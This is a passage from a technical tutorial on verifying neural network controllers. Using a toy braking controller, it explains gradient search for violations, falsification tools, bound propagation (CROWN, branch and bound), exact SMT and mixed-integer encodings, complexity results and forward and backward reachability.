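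Multiplying together the largest amplification factor of each network layer gives a safe bound on the margin's slope, but this bound is usually far too high. For a network with five inputs, a bound ten times too high multiplies the number of samples needed by 100,000. The steepest slope seen among the samples is not a safe replacement, because the margin may be steeper elsewhere.

Methods that simulate whole trajectories have the same problem. They bound how far apart two trajectories from neighbouring starting states can drift, then use that bound to turn a finite set of simulations into an over-approximation of everything the system can do. Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) warn in *NExG* that the number of simulations needed may grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

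### Gradient descent on the margin

Random sampling ignores a useful clue: each margin it computes shows how close that state is to a violation. Gradient descent uses this. The gradient gives the direction in which the margin rises fastest, and software obtains it by the same calculation that trains the network, except that the weights stay fixed and the state changes. The search then runs as follows:

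1. Draw a random starting state from the region.
2. Compute the margin and its gradient at that state.
3. Take a small step against the gradient. If an input leaves its range, set it back to the nearest limit.
4. Stop if the margin is negative. Otherwise go back to step 2, and after a fixed number of steps start again from a new random state.

This is projected gradient descent, the search that α,β-CROWN runs first. A graphics processor can follow thousands of starting states at once.

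For the braking controller, the search starts at (0.5, 0.4), where the margin is 0.5. At this state the margin equals 0.6 − s + g, so the gradient is (−1, 1), and a step against it raises the speed and reduces the gap. With a step size of 0.1, the search moves to (0.6, 0.3), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1). The margin falls to 0.3, then 0.1, then −0.1, so the third step finds a witness.

From (0.3, 0.8), the same search fails. The unit ReLU(s + g − 1) is active there and ReLU(s − g) is not, so the margin is s + g − 0.4 and the gradient is (1, 1). One step leads to (0.2, 0.7), where both units are inactive. The margin is 0.6 there and at all nearby states, so the gradient is zero and the search stops. Longer steps don't help, because they reduce speed and gap equally, and the unit that produces the violations, ReLU(s − g), is active only when s exceeds g.

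Every start with s below g fails in this way, and every start with s above g reaches a violation within about six steps. A start therefore succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 6% for a random draw, and five starts all fail about 3% of the time. Because each start takes several steps, the gain over sampling is modest with two inputs. It can be much larger with more inputs, because the violating states may fill only a tiny share of the volume while the slope still leads to them from far away.

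One remedy is to treat an inactive unit as if it had a small slope instead of none when computing the direction. With a slope of 0.1, the search at (0.2, 0.7) moves to reduce the gap, crosses into the half where s exceeds g, and then finds a violation. The test for a witness must still use the real margin.

In a network with hundreds of units, the gradient vanishes only if every path from the inputs to the margin runs through an inactive unit. A more common obstacle is a local minimum, a state where the margin is still positive but is higher in every direction nearby. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that gradient descent is fast but typically finds only such a minimum. The search therefore starts from many points to improve the odds of finding a violation. If every attempt fails, the 3/n rule gives only an upper limit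 on the share of starting states from which this search succeeds.

The edge of the region can also hinder the search. Resetting an input to its limit works when the region is a box, but Yang and colleagues search regions with curved boundaries defined by their networks. Near such a boundary, an ordinary search has to keep shortening its steps to stay inside. Their method turns the search direction until it runs along the boundary, which allows longer steps.

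### Searching over whole trajectories

The searches described so far choose a state directly. A tester who has a simulator of the whole system and a requirement about its behaviour over time, such as "the car never hits the obstacle", can instead use a falsification tool. The tool searches over starting states and outside influences, such as the movements of a vehicle ahead, and runs the simulator on each candidate. The states the controller meets during a run depend on its own actions. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, classify falsification as a method with weaker guarantees than verification.

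The tools steer the search using a number that serves as the margin for a whole run. This number is called robustness, but it doesn't measure whether small changes of state leave the action unchanged. It is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and the further it is from zero, the clearer the result. For a requirement that must hold at all times, robustness is the lowest value of the margin during the run.

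*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. With full throttle at the first three of seven control points and none afterwards, the car reaches a top speed of 119.6 in that period, which gives a robustness of 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, which violates the limit and gives a robustness of −0.2. Random sampling found no violation in any of ten runs, which is unsurprising if several inputs must all be near their maximum.

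Many simulators provide no gradients, and each run can take a lot of computation. Several tools therefore build a faster approximation of the system, called a surrogate. They run a few simulations, fit the surrogate to them, search the surrogate for the worst input, and try this input on the real simulator. If it causes no violation there, they repeat the cycle, usually after using the new run to improve the surrogate. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) uses a neural network as one such surrogate, so that gradient attacks written for neural networks work on it. The paper's tool excludes a candidate from the next search if the real system does not confirm it.

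Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare methods on problems from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. Two of the systems have neural controllers: one holds a magnet at a target height above a coil, and the other regulates pressure in a steam condenser. Both controllers output a command directly, so the requirements concern the system's behaviour, not a ranking of scores. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic magnet requirement: whenever the magnet is off target by more than roughly 3%, it must return to within that tolerance in at most two seconds and then stay there for one second.

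The table shows how many of ten runs found a violation, with the average number of simulations in successful runs. FReaK, the strongest tool in the 2025 competition on these problems, fits a linear surrogate. The last column shows the researchers' own method, in which a language model (GPT-5 mini) reads the requirement and the results so far and proposes the next input. The competition allowed up to 1,500 simulations per run, but the language model had only 100.

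| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, return to target | 10 of 10 (38.6) | 10 of 10 (2.0) | 1 of 10 (97.0) |
| Magnet, looser tolerance | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (30.9) | 0 of 10 |
| Magnet, detailed settling pattern | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (192.3) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| Steam condenser, pressure range | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (45.1) | 0 of 10 |

In three of the four rows, random sampling never found a violation. If each run used its full budget, that is 15,000 simulations per requirement, and by the 3/n rule the violating share of the sampled inputs is below about 0.02%. Yet FReaK found a violation of each of these requirements in every run, in fewer than 200 simulations on average.

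No method is best in every case, though. The language model needed only one simulation for the settling pattern, compared with 192 for FReaK, but it failed on two of the other requirements. Simulation counts also leave out the time a tool spends choosing what to simulate, which for GPT-5 mini on the car model was about 82 seconds per proposal.

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, tried to falsify the same magnet controller with a budget of ten experiments. They distilled a neural network into a formula for the system's motion, then used this formula as a surrogate on which an optimiser searched for the worst input. They falsified the first two magnet requirements in all ten runs, within four iterations, and the settling pattern in six of ten runs, with 4.8 experiments on average. They took the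 figures for competing tools from the 2024 competition without rerunning the tools. To judge their method fairly, they also discarded violations found when the optimiser had failed to converge. Someone who only wants an answer to the existence query would keep those violations, since a violation on the real system counts however it was found.

Flat stretches in the objective hinder these searches, as inactive ReLU units hinder gradient descent. Some of the car model's requirements concern the selected gear, which is a whole number, so robustness stays constant over wide ranges of inputs and gives the search no direction. The language model found no violation of two of these requirements. Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect with MDPFuzz, a tool that looks for failures where the controller earns little reward. In the pole-balancing task, every successful run earns the same reward, and MDPFuzz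 needed 2,341 tests on average, almost five times as many as random testing. In the valley task, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, not counting 2,000 preparatory ones.

### Adaptive stress testing

A falsifier that only minimises robustness may return a run that depends on a very improbable series of sensor errors. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner acts as the tester. At each time step, the learner picks a disturbance, such as an error in a measured distance. The simulator then advances the system under test and reports whether a failure has occurred. In the best-known application, Lee and colleagues looked for the most likely ways that aircraft using a prototype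 collision avoidance system could collide in mid-air.

In the usual formulation, the learner receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability as a reward, and a penalty if the run ends without a failure. The logarithms add up over the run, so among runs that end in failure, the most probable one has the highest total reward. Suppose the braking car's measurements of the gap have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, and that two error patterns over four time steps would each cause a collision. The first has an error of 4σ at the first step and none afterwards, so its log-probability is 8 below that of four perfect measurements. The second has an error of σ at every step, so its log-probability is only 4 × 0.5 = 2 below. The second pattern is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, so the learner should come to choose it over the first.

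Reinforcement learning can also guide a search that ignores likelihood. CRLFal, which was new to the 2026 competition that Khandait and colleagues describe, rewards its learner at each step for how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. This is enough for an existence query, because an improbable violation answers it as well as a probable one. Likelihood matters when an engineer has to decide which of several failures to fix first, and the ranking is only as good as the assumed probabilities of the disturbances.

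## Proving that no state violates the ordering

A search that finds no violating state does not answer the universal query, however many states it tries. To answer it, a verifier has to handle all the states in a region at once. It computes which scores the network can produce over the whole region and checks whether any of them put the actions in the wrong order.

### The set of possible scores

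A network's reachable set for a region is the set of outputs it can produce from states in that region. For the braking controller, each output is a pair of scores, which we can plot as a point with the braking score on the first axis and the score for holding speed on the second. Over the alert zone, these points fill a triangle with corners at (0.6, 0), (1.6, 0) and (0.6, 1). The ranking is wrong wherever holding speed scores higher than braking. The points where this happens form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a straight line. Answering the existence query means checking whether the triangle extends into this half-space. It does, because the state (1, 0) produces the corner (0.6, 1), which lies inside it.

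Determining whether any state violates the ordering is an output reachability problem. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) defines this problem as deciding, given a network and a description of valid inputs and valid outputs, whether some valid input leads to a valid output. For a preference ordering, the "valid" outputs are the ones that violate it, so a yes answer means that the ordering fails for some valid input.

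The exact set is easy to draw for two ReLU units, but with hundreds of units it can consist of an enormous number of pieces. Verifiers therefore usually compute a simpler set that contains it, called an over-approximation. If this larger set lies outside the half-space, the ordering holds throughout the region. If the two overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of scores that no state produces.

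### Interval bounds

The simplest over-approximation computes ranges through the network, one layer at a time. In the alert zone, s and g both lie between 0 and 1, so s + g − 1 and s − g both lie between −1 and 1. After the ReLU units, both ranges are 0 to 1. The braking score is therefore between 0.6 and 1.6, and the score for holding speed is between 0 and 1. The margin is then between 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and 1.6 − 0 = 1.6.

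These bounds don't settle whether any state violates the ordering, because the range from −0.4 to 1.6 includes margins for both violating and compliant states. Both limits happen to be exact, since the margin is −0.4 at (1, 0) and 1.6 at (1, 1), but the calculation doesn't show this. A controller with no violations could also have a lower bound of −0.4.

Interval bounds are loose because they do not account for different parts of the network depending on the same inputs. The ranges above allow a braking score of 1.6 together with a score of 1 for holding speed, but no state produces this pair because the first score requires the largest possible gap and the second requires the smallest.

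The bound also depends on when the verifier subtracts the scores. Suppose the network added the term 10s to both scores. The margin would stay the same, but the two ranges would become 0.6 to 11.6 and 0 to 11, and subtracting them would give a lower bound of −10.4. Deep Q-networks have this problem in practice, because the scores of all actions tend to be high in good states and low in bad ones. If the verifier builds the subtraction into the last layer, the shared term cancels before it can widen the range.

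The bounds get looser as the network gets deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this when they split a verifier across two graphics processors and had to use interval bounds for some hidden units. With four layers of 256 units, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6; with six layers, they moved by up to 792. The six-layer bounds were still correct, but too wide to be useful for comparing two scores.

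### Linear bounds

Tighter methods bound each unit by straight lines, which keep track of the inputs. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. A method called CROWN substitutes such lines for every unit and works backwards from the output until it has a linear function of the state that never exceeds the margin. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is always at a corner, so it is easy to compute.

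On the whole alert zone, no method can improve on −0.4, because the margin really does fall that low. The difference appears on the strip where g is at least 0.3. There, s − g is at most 0.7, and interval bounds give a margin of at least 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, which leaves the strip open. The linear bound is

m ≥ 0.6 + λ(s + g − 1) − 0.41(s − g + 1)

where 0.41 is 0.7/1.7, rounded. With λ = 0, its lowest value is again −0.1, and with λ = 1 it is about −0.39. With λ = 0.4, it is 0.02, so the ordering holds on the whole strip, which is 70% of the zone.

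The slope therefore decides whether the proof succeeds, and any slope between 0 and 1 is safe to use. α-CROWN gives each unit its own slope, α, and adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. This resembles the gradient search for violations, but it changes the slopes instead of the state, and each value it reaches is a guaranteed lower bound on the margin.

### Branch and bound

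If the bounds on a region are too loose to prove the ordering, the verifier can split the region into parts and compute new bounds for each. These bounds are tighter because the inputs vary less within a smaller part. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the complete procedure, called branch and bound, in which the verifier sets aside the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

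The table shows the procedure on the alert zone, using only interval bounds.

| Part of the zone | Bounds on the margin | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.4 to 1.6 | Open, so split at s = 0.5 |
| s at most 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.1 | Ordering proved |
| s at least 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.6 | Open, so split at g = 0.5 |
| s and g both at least 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.6 | Ordering proved |
| s at least 0.5, g at most 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.1 | Open, so test a state |

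In the first proved part, s is at most 0.5, so s − g is also at most 0.5. Holding speed therefore scores at most 0.5, and braking always scores at least 0.6. In the upper right quarter, g is at least 0.5, so s − g is again at most 0.5.

That leaves the quarter with high speeds and small gaps. Testing its midpoint, (0.75, 0.25), gives a margin of 0.1, so it finds no violation. A better candidate is the state where the linear bound is lowest. In this quarter, s − g is never negative, so the unit is always active, and with λ = 0 the bound is 0.6 − s + g, which is lowest at (1, 0). The verifier runs the controller on that state, gets a margin of −0.4 and returns SAT.

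The ordering is therefore proved on 75% of the square and violated somewhere in the remaining quarter. A verifier would normally report only the violation, because one violating state settles the query. The engineer may still want the partial proof, since it shows that every violation lies in that quarter. Splitting the quarter further would locate the violations more precisely.

Each state the verifier tests gives an upper limit on the lowest margin in the region, and the bounds give a lower limit. The query is settled once the lower limit reaches 0 or the upper limit falls below 0. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) work on both limits at once. Their verifier finds the upper limit by solving an optimisation problem that represents every ReLU unit exactly. On two standard sets of small images, these upper limits were much tighter than those from projected gradient descent.

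#### Where to cut

The verifier can cut along the inputs, as in the table, or along the units. Cutting along a unit means treating the states where it is active separately from those where it is inactive. The unit ReLU(s − g) is inactive in every state with s at most g. Holding speed scores 0 in those states, so the margin is at least 0.6, and this one cut proves the ordering on half the square. The remaining half is a triangle, and a method that tracks only the range of each input cannot use the triangle's slanted edge.

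β-CROWN solves this problem. In the active case, z = s − g is at least 0, so subtracting βz from a lower bound, for any β of at least 0, gives another valid lower bound. The verifier adjusts β together with the slopes to find the best one. This avoids solving a separate optimisation problem exactly for each part, so a graphics processor can compute bounds for thousands of parts at once. α,β-CROWN takes its name from these two sets of numbers.

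Cutting along inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving every input once gives four parts for the braking controller and 32 for ACAS Xu, but more than 30 million for the 25 inputs of Pensieve, the video controller. A verifier avoids most of these cuts by leaving proved parts whole and cutting along the input that matters most. Zangooei and colleagues developed diffRL, a framework that turns requirements on pairs of states into existence queries, and still found cuts along inputs more effective than cuts along units. They also extended α,β-CROWN to combine input cuts with a technique that uses the conditions on the scores to tighten the bounds inside the network. For example, if a query requires one action to have the top score, the verifier can ignore all states in which another action scores higher.

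Cutting along inputs can fail to prove the ordering when a margin is exactly 0. The ordering holds on the strip where g is at least 0.2, but there are ties along the lower edge from (0.8, 0.2) to (1, 0.2). For a small square of width h on that part of the edge, interval bounds show only that the margin is at least −h. This bound stays below 0 however small the squares become, so the proof never finishes. The tool ProVe therefore stops cutting at a set precision, as Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Linear bounds avoid this problem because, with λ = 1, they show that the margin on these squares is at least 2g − 0.4, which is never negative on the strip.

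### Exact encodings of ReLU

A verifier can describe the network exactly and give the description to a general-purpose solver, instead of starting with loose bounds and refining them. This works for ReLU networks because each unit is linear on either side of zero.

One kind of solver handles satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, which means finding values that satisfy a combination of logical and arithmetical conditions. A unit with input z and output y becomes

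(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z)

and the solver has to choose one side of the "or" for each unit. Once it has chosen a side for every unit, only linear conditions remain, and linear programming can decide quickly whether any state meets them all.

The braking controller has two units, each either active or inactive, which gives four cases. If the unit for holding speed is inactive, the controller prefers braking by a margin of at least 0.6, whether or not the other unit is active. If only the unit for holding speed is active, the margin is 0.6 − s + g, which is negative when s exceeds g by more than 0.6. If both are active, the margin is 2g − 0.4, which is negative when g is below 0.2. The solver can stop at the first violation it finds, but to prove there is none, it has to rule out a violation in all four cases.

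An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The 2017 solver Reluplex made such networks manageable by delaying the split into cases. It temporarily let a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, repaired these inconsistencies one at a time, and split a unit into its two cases only when repairs kept failing. Its successor Marabou adds up all the inconsistencies and tries to reduce the total to zero. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, another tool, NeuralSAT, records combinations of unit states that it has found impossible, so it can skip every later case that contains them.

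The other common encoding is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It adds a variable δ for each unit, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ uδ

y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The first and third conditions force y to be 0 when δ = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal z when δ = 1. The solver then minimizes the margin. For the alert zone, the minimum is −0.4 at the state (1, 0), so this state violates the ordering. A minimum of 0 or more would have proved that the ordering holds throughout the zone.

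If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the highest y this encoding allows is u(z − l)/(u − l), the same linear upper bound that CROWN uses. Mixed-integer solvers start from this relaxed problem and then branch and bound on the δ variables. They also need values for l and u, and tight ones help. If the bounds show that a unit is always active or always inactive in the region, it needs no δ. Zangooei and colleagues therefore compute bounds first and give a δ only to the undecided units.

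### Why the problem is hard

For ReLU networks, the existence query is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For the existence query, the certificate can be the list of active units, from which linear programming can find a witness quickly. This is safer than using the witness itself, which might need a great many digits. "Complete" means that the query is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

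One of the competition's benchmarks, described by Ladner and colleagues, shows why existence queries are hard. It turns logical formulas into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 only if the formula is true, and another becomes positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1. Finding an input with the required outputs is then the same as finding values that make the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem. A verifier that quickly answered every existence query would therefore also solve all such formulas quickly.

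The first proof of this result came with Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. They showed separately that it remains NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

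The universal query is the complement of the existence query, so it is coNP-complete. A single violating state is a short certificate for a "no" answer, but a "yes" generally has no certificate as convenient, and a branch-and-bound proof consists of all the subproblems the verifier had to examine. The results on the logical formulas reflect this difference. Of the 100 formulas, 50 are satisfiable (SAT) and 50 are unsatisfiable (UNSAT). Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100. Four others found all 50 witnesses but completed only 39, 1, 0 and 0 of the 50 UNSAT proofs.

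Because the problem is NP-complete, a complete verifier may need time that grows exponentially with the number of units in the worst case, but a particular controller may be easier to check. In a small region, most units may be either active for every state or inactive for every state, which leaves few cases to distinguish. The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Another benchmark in the competition replaces networks with ones that compute the same outputs but have more undecided units, which makes the proofs harder without changing any verdict.

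### What "unknown" means

A verifier may return "unknown", which *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) calls "unsure". An incomplete method may do so because its bounds are too loose to decide whether the ordering holds, and it cannot refine them. A complete method may do so because it ran out of time or memory, or reached the precision at which it stops splitting the set of states.

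Whatever its cause, an "unknown" result leaves open whether a violation exists, even if the tool searched for hours and found none. α,β-CROWN would return "unknown" if it had proved 99% of the region and the remaining 1% were full of violations. A timeout gives no estimate of how likely a violation is, whereas a random search that finds no violation at least bounds the violation rate.

A longer time limit or a different engine may settle a query that is still undecided. Some tools can also report which parts of the region they have proved, so the user can limit a new query to the rest. If none of this works, the user can shrink the region until a proof succeeds and let the controller act only there, with a simpler fallback rule elsewhere.

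### How far diffRL's proofs reach

Zangooei and colleagues ran their queries on three engines: Marabou for SMT, Gurobi for mixed-integer programs and α,β-CROWN for branch and bound. Each query had a 600-second limit. They call an UNSAT result "safe" and a SAT result "unsafe".

The Pensieve queries covered 60%, 80% or 100% of each input's range. The engines settled most queries at 60% and 80%, but many more remained unknown at 100%, especially for robustness, where every input may shift. Going from 80% to 100% makes the region about 70 times as large, because the increase multiplies across 19 of the 25 inputs. The other six only list the available bitrates.

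They also checked versions of the controller saved at intervals during training. One requirement was that the bitrate must not drop sharply when the measured throughput rises. Early versions violated it more often than later ones, but a few violations remained at the end of training. Some queries went from safe to unsafe with further training. A proof holds only for the exact weights the verifier analysed, so the queries have to be run again after any retraining.

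Two Pensieve networks, one with 103,174 parameters and the other with 27,142, earned nearly identical rewards throughout training, but the smaller one had about 45% fewer unknown results. Anyone who intends to verify a controller therefore has good reason to try a smaller network first. For CMARS, which allocates radio capacity, the network with three hidden layers had more unknowns and substantially more violations than the one with two when there were 15 possible allocations.

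No engine was best throughout. Only two engines could handle the larger Pensieve network, because Marabou does not support its structure, and about 60% of the queries settled for that network were settled by just one of the two. For the smaller Pensieve network, the figure was about 35%. The mixed-integer solver was the only engine to settle every query for the smaller CMARS networks, but it ran out of time on some queries for the larger ones. On one of the larger networks, Marabou found up to 30% more violations. α,β-CROWN might have done better on other hardware, because it is designed for graphics processors and the paper lists only an ordinary processor for these experiments.

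The choice of engine also affected the results for Aurora, the congestion controller whose three requirements held on the middle 70% of each input's range but failed on the full ranges. All three engines proved the requirements on the smaller region. On the full ranges, only the mixed-integer solver found the violations. Marabou and α,β-CROWN timed out and returned "unknown" for every requirement, so those two engines alone would not have revealed the failures.

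### Current limits

When the Reluplex researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition gave the tools 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all of them, proving that 139 had no violation and finding one in each of the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs on the list.

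A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple runs a gradient search, computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, and then stops without splitting. On the same problems, it found 38 of the 47 violations but only 54 of the 139 proofs. Simple tools can therefore often find a violating state in a small controller, but most of the proofs needed branch and bound or another complete method.

Over the whole main track, α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

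The remaining problems are mostly about image recognition, where thousands of inputs can vary at once. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. In its creator's tests, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per query and timed out on 2,994 of 60,000. In the competition, the best tool solved 38 of 60 selected queries, which included many of the hard ones.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, though. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements for an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of those requirements let only one pixel vary. Most tools failed on a benchmark about the stability of a simulated drone, whose network has 275 parameters and six inputs. Two tools solved all 80 problems, while the next best found 9 of the 12 violations and completed none of the 68 proofs.

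For very large networks, memory can run out before time does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes, and the verifier must also store its linear bounds. When they split both between two graphics processors, each needed 13.5 gigabytes instead of 26.8, but the bounds became looser in deeper networks. Splitting only the weights did not change the bounds and saved 34–39% of peak memory on networks with wide layers. During branch and bound, however, the slopes α took up the most memory, and neither method splits those.

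A controller like the ones in this section rarely reaches that limit. Its weights fit easily into memory, and the running time depends mainly on how many parts the verifier has to examine. This number depends on the width of the region, how many units are undecided there and how close the margin comes to zero. If the lowest margin is well above zero, loose bounds are enough and the proof is short, but if it is barely positive, the verifier needs many cuts to rule out a violation.

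## Asking whether the controller can reach a violating state

The queries up to this point treat all states in a region alike, whether or not the machine can ever get into them. In operation, a controller meets only the states that its starting state, its own earlier actions and its surroundings lead to. The question then becomes whether the system can enter a violating state from its allowed starting states. If I is the set of allowed starting states, V the set of violating states and xₖ the state after k decisions, the existence query is

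∃x₀ ∈ I, ∃k ≥ 0: xₖ ∈ V

and the universal query is

∀x₀ ∈ I, ∀k ≥ 0: xₖ ∉ V

Checking whether the controller can reach a violating state is closed-loop verification, because it covers the controller together with the system it steers, which control engineers call the plant. Open-loop verification checks the controller's decisions in isolation.

A closed-loop query needs a model of how each action changes the state. For the braking car, let s = 0 mean standing still and g = 0 mean touching the obstacle. In each step, braking lowers s by 0.2, but not below 0, and holding speed leaves s unchanged. Either way, the gap shrinks by 0.05 times the speed at the start of the step. If the two scores are tied, the car brakes. From (1, 0.22), the car behaves as follows.

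| Step | Speed | Gap | Margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.04 | Brake |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.17 | −0.03 | Hold speed |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.13 | −0.07 | Hold speed |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | −0.11 | Hold speed |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.15 | Hold speed |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.01 | −0.19 | Hold speed, and collide |

The starting state satisfies the ordering, so an open-loop check of that state finds no violation. Braking then takes the car into a violating state, and it never brakes again. If it had kept braking, it would have stopped with a gap of 0.07.

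V can also be a set of physical failures, such as collisions, as it is in much of the research. The two choices of V can give different answers. When the car starts at (0.5, 0.01), it brakes, as the ordering requires, but still hits the obstacle because it starts too close.

### Following the system forwards

Forward reachability computes where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on, for all starting states at once:

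1. Begin with the set of allowed starting states.
2. Bound the network's scores over this set, using the methods for a single network pass, to find every action it might take there.
3. Apply each of these actions to the whole set, and compute a set that contains all the resulting states.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps V. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new set.

Suppose the car starts with s between 0.5 and 0.7 and g between 0.4 and 0.5. Interval bounds are enough to show that it brakes at every step.

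| Step | Speed | Gap | Margin is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.365 to 0.475 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.325 to 0.455 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.32 to 0.455 | 0.6 |

After four steps the car is standing still, so the set stops changing. The car therefore never enters a violating state from any of these starts, although the alert zone contains many violating states. Most systems don't come to rest like this, so their proofs cover only the number of steps that the tool has computed.

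The boxes in the table contain some states that the car cannot reach. The box for step 1 includes (0.3, 0.365), but a car that has just slowed from 0.5 to 0.3 has used up only 0.025 of its gap, so its gap is still at least 0.375. These extra states do not invalidate the proof. Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain why by induction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. The first set contains all true starting states, and if one set contains all the true states at its step, so does the next.

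Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, applied this approach to VerticalCAS, a simplified collision avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. They divided the states into 3.65 million cells and used Reluplex to find which of the nine advisories the networks could give in each cell. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 processor-hours. They then followed which cells the system could reach, second by second, from 40 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally until they do. This proved that the aircraft are at least 100 feet apart vertically at that moment, provided that the intruder flies level and the pilot follows each advisory immediately, with an acceleration within set limits.

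The proof depends on those limits. The reachable set overlapped the collision zone when Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot accelerate at up to 0.5 g, and also when they let the pilot react up to three seconds late. For the delayed pilot, the proof held again after they added a rule that the system may reverse the direction of its advice only once.

### What a hit or a miss proves

An over-approximation can prove that the system stays out of V but, as with a single network pass, an overlap with V is inconclusive. Simulation has the opposite weakness. Each simulated state is one that the model can reach, but other runs may go elsewhere. The same is true of an under-approximation, a set that contains only reachable states. This gives four cases:

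| What the tool computes | It meets the violating set | It misses the violating set |
|---|---|---|
| An over-approximation of the reachable states | Inconclusive | Proof that the system never enters the violating set in the steps covered |
| A simulated run or an under-approximation | Witness | Inconclusive |

The top left case can arise even for the braking car. Suppose the car starts with s between 0.6 and 1 and g between 0.26 and 0.3. Interval bounds put the margin between −0.14 and 0.6, so the tool must allow both actions. If the car held its speed from (1, 0.26), it would be at (1, 0.21) after one step and at (1, 0.16) after two, which is a violating state, so the computed set meets V. But the real controller brakes from every one of these starts until the car stops. Splitting the starting speeds at 0.8 and 0.9 makes the bounds tight enough to prove this.

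Tighter bounds can turn an inconclusive answer into a proof without changing the controller. Xie and Alanwar study how to choose the polynomials that many tools use to approximate curved functions. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point, while a Chebyshev polynomial is fitted to the whole range. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, with polynomials of degree 10, the Taylor bounds were 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the function's true range, and the Chebyshev bounds were 1.3 times as wide. With Chebyshev bounds, some requirements changed from unknown to proved.

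Both inconclusive cases can occur together. Julian and Kochenderfer also studied a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. They added a disturbance to its engine, whose control signal ranges from −1 to 1. Forward reachability proved that the car always reaches the top if the disturbance is at most 0.25. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car still reached the top at every level below 0.5. For levels between 0.25 and 0.5, there was neither a proof nor a failed run. Simulations with random disturbances would not have revealed any limit, because the disturbances averaged out and their level made no difference.

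An ordinary simulation only approximates the equations of continuous motion, so even a "witness" it finds needs checking. The tool CORA therefore starts with random simulations and, if one violates the requirement, recomputes that run with guaranteed bounds (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

### Working backwards from the violations

Backward reachability starts from V and finds the states that lead into it. If the search reaches an allowed starting state, the system can fail from there. If it runs out of earlier states first, no start outside the states it has collected can lead to V.

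For the braking car we can do this by hand. A compliant state (s, g) makes the car brake, so the next state is (s − 0.2, g − 0.05s), with a speed of at most 0.8. At such speeds a state violates the ordering only if its speed exceeds its gap by more than 0.6. The next state is therefore a violation exactly when

g < 1.05s − 0.8

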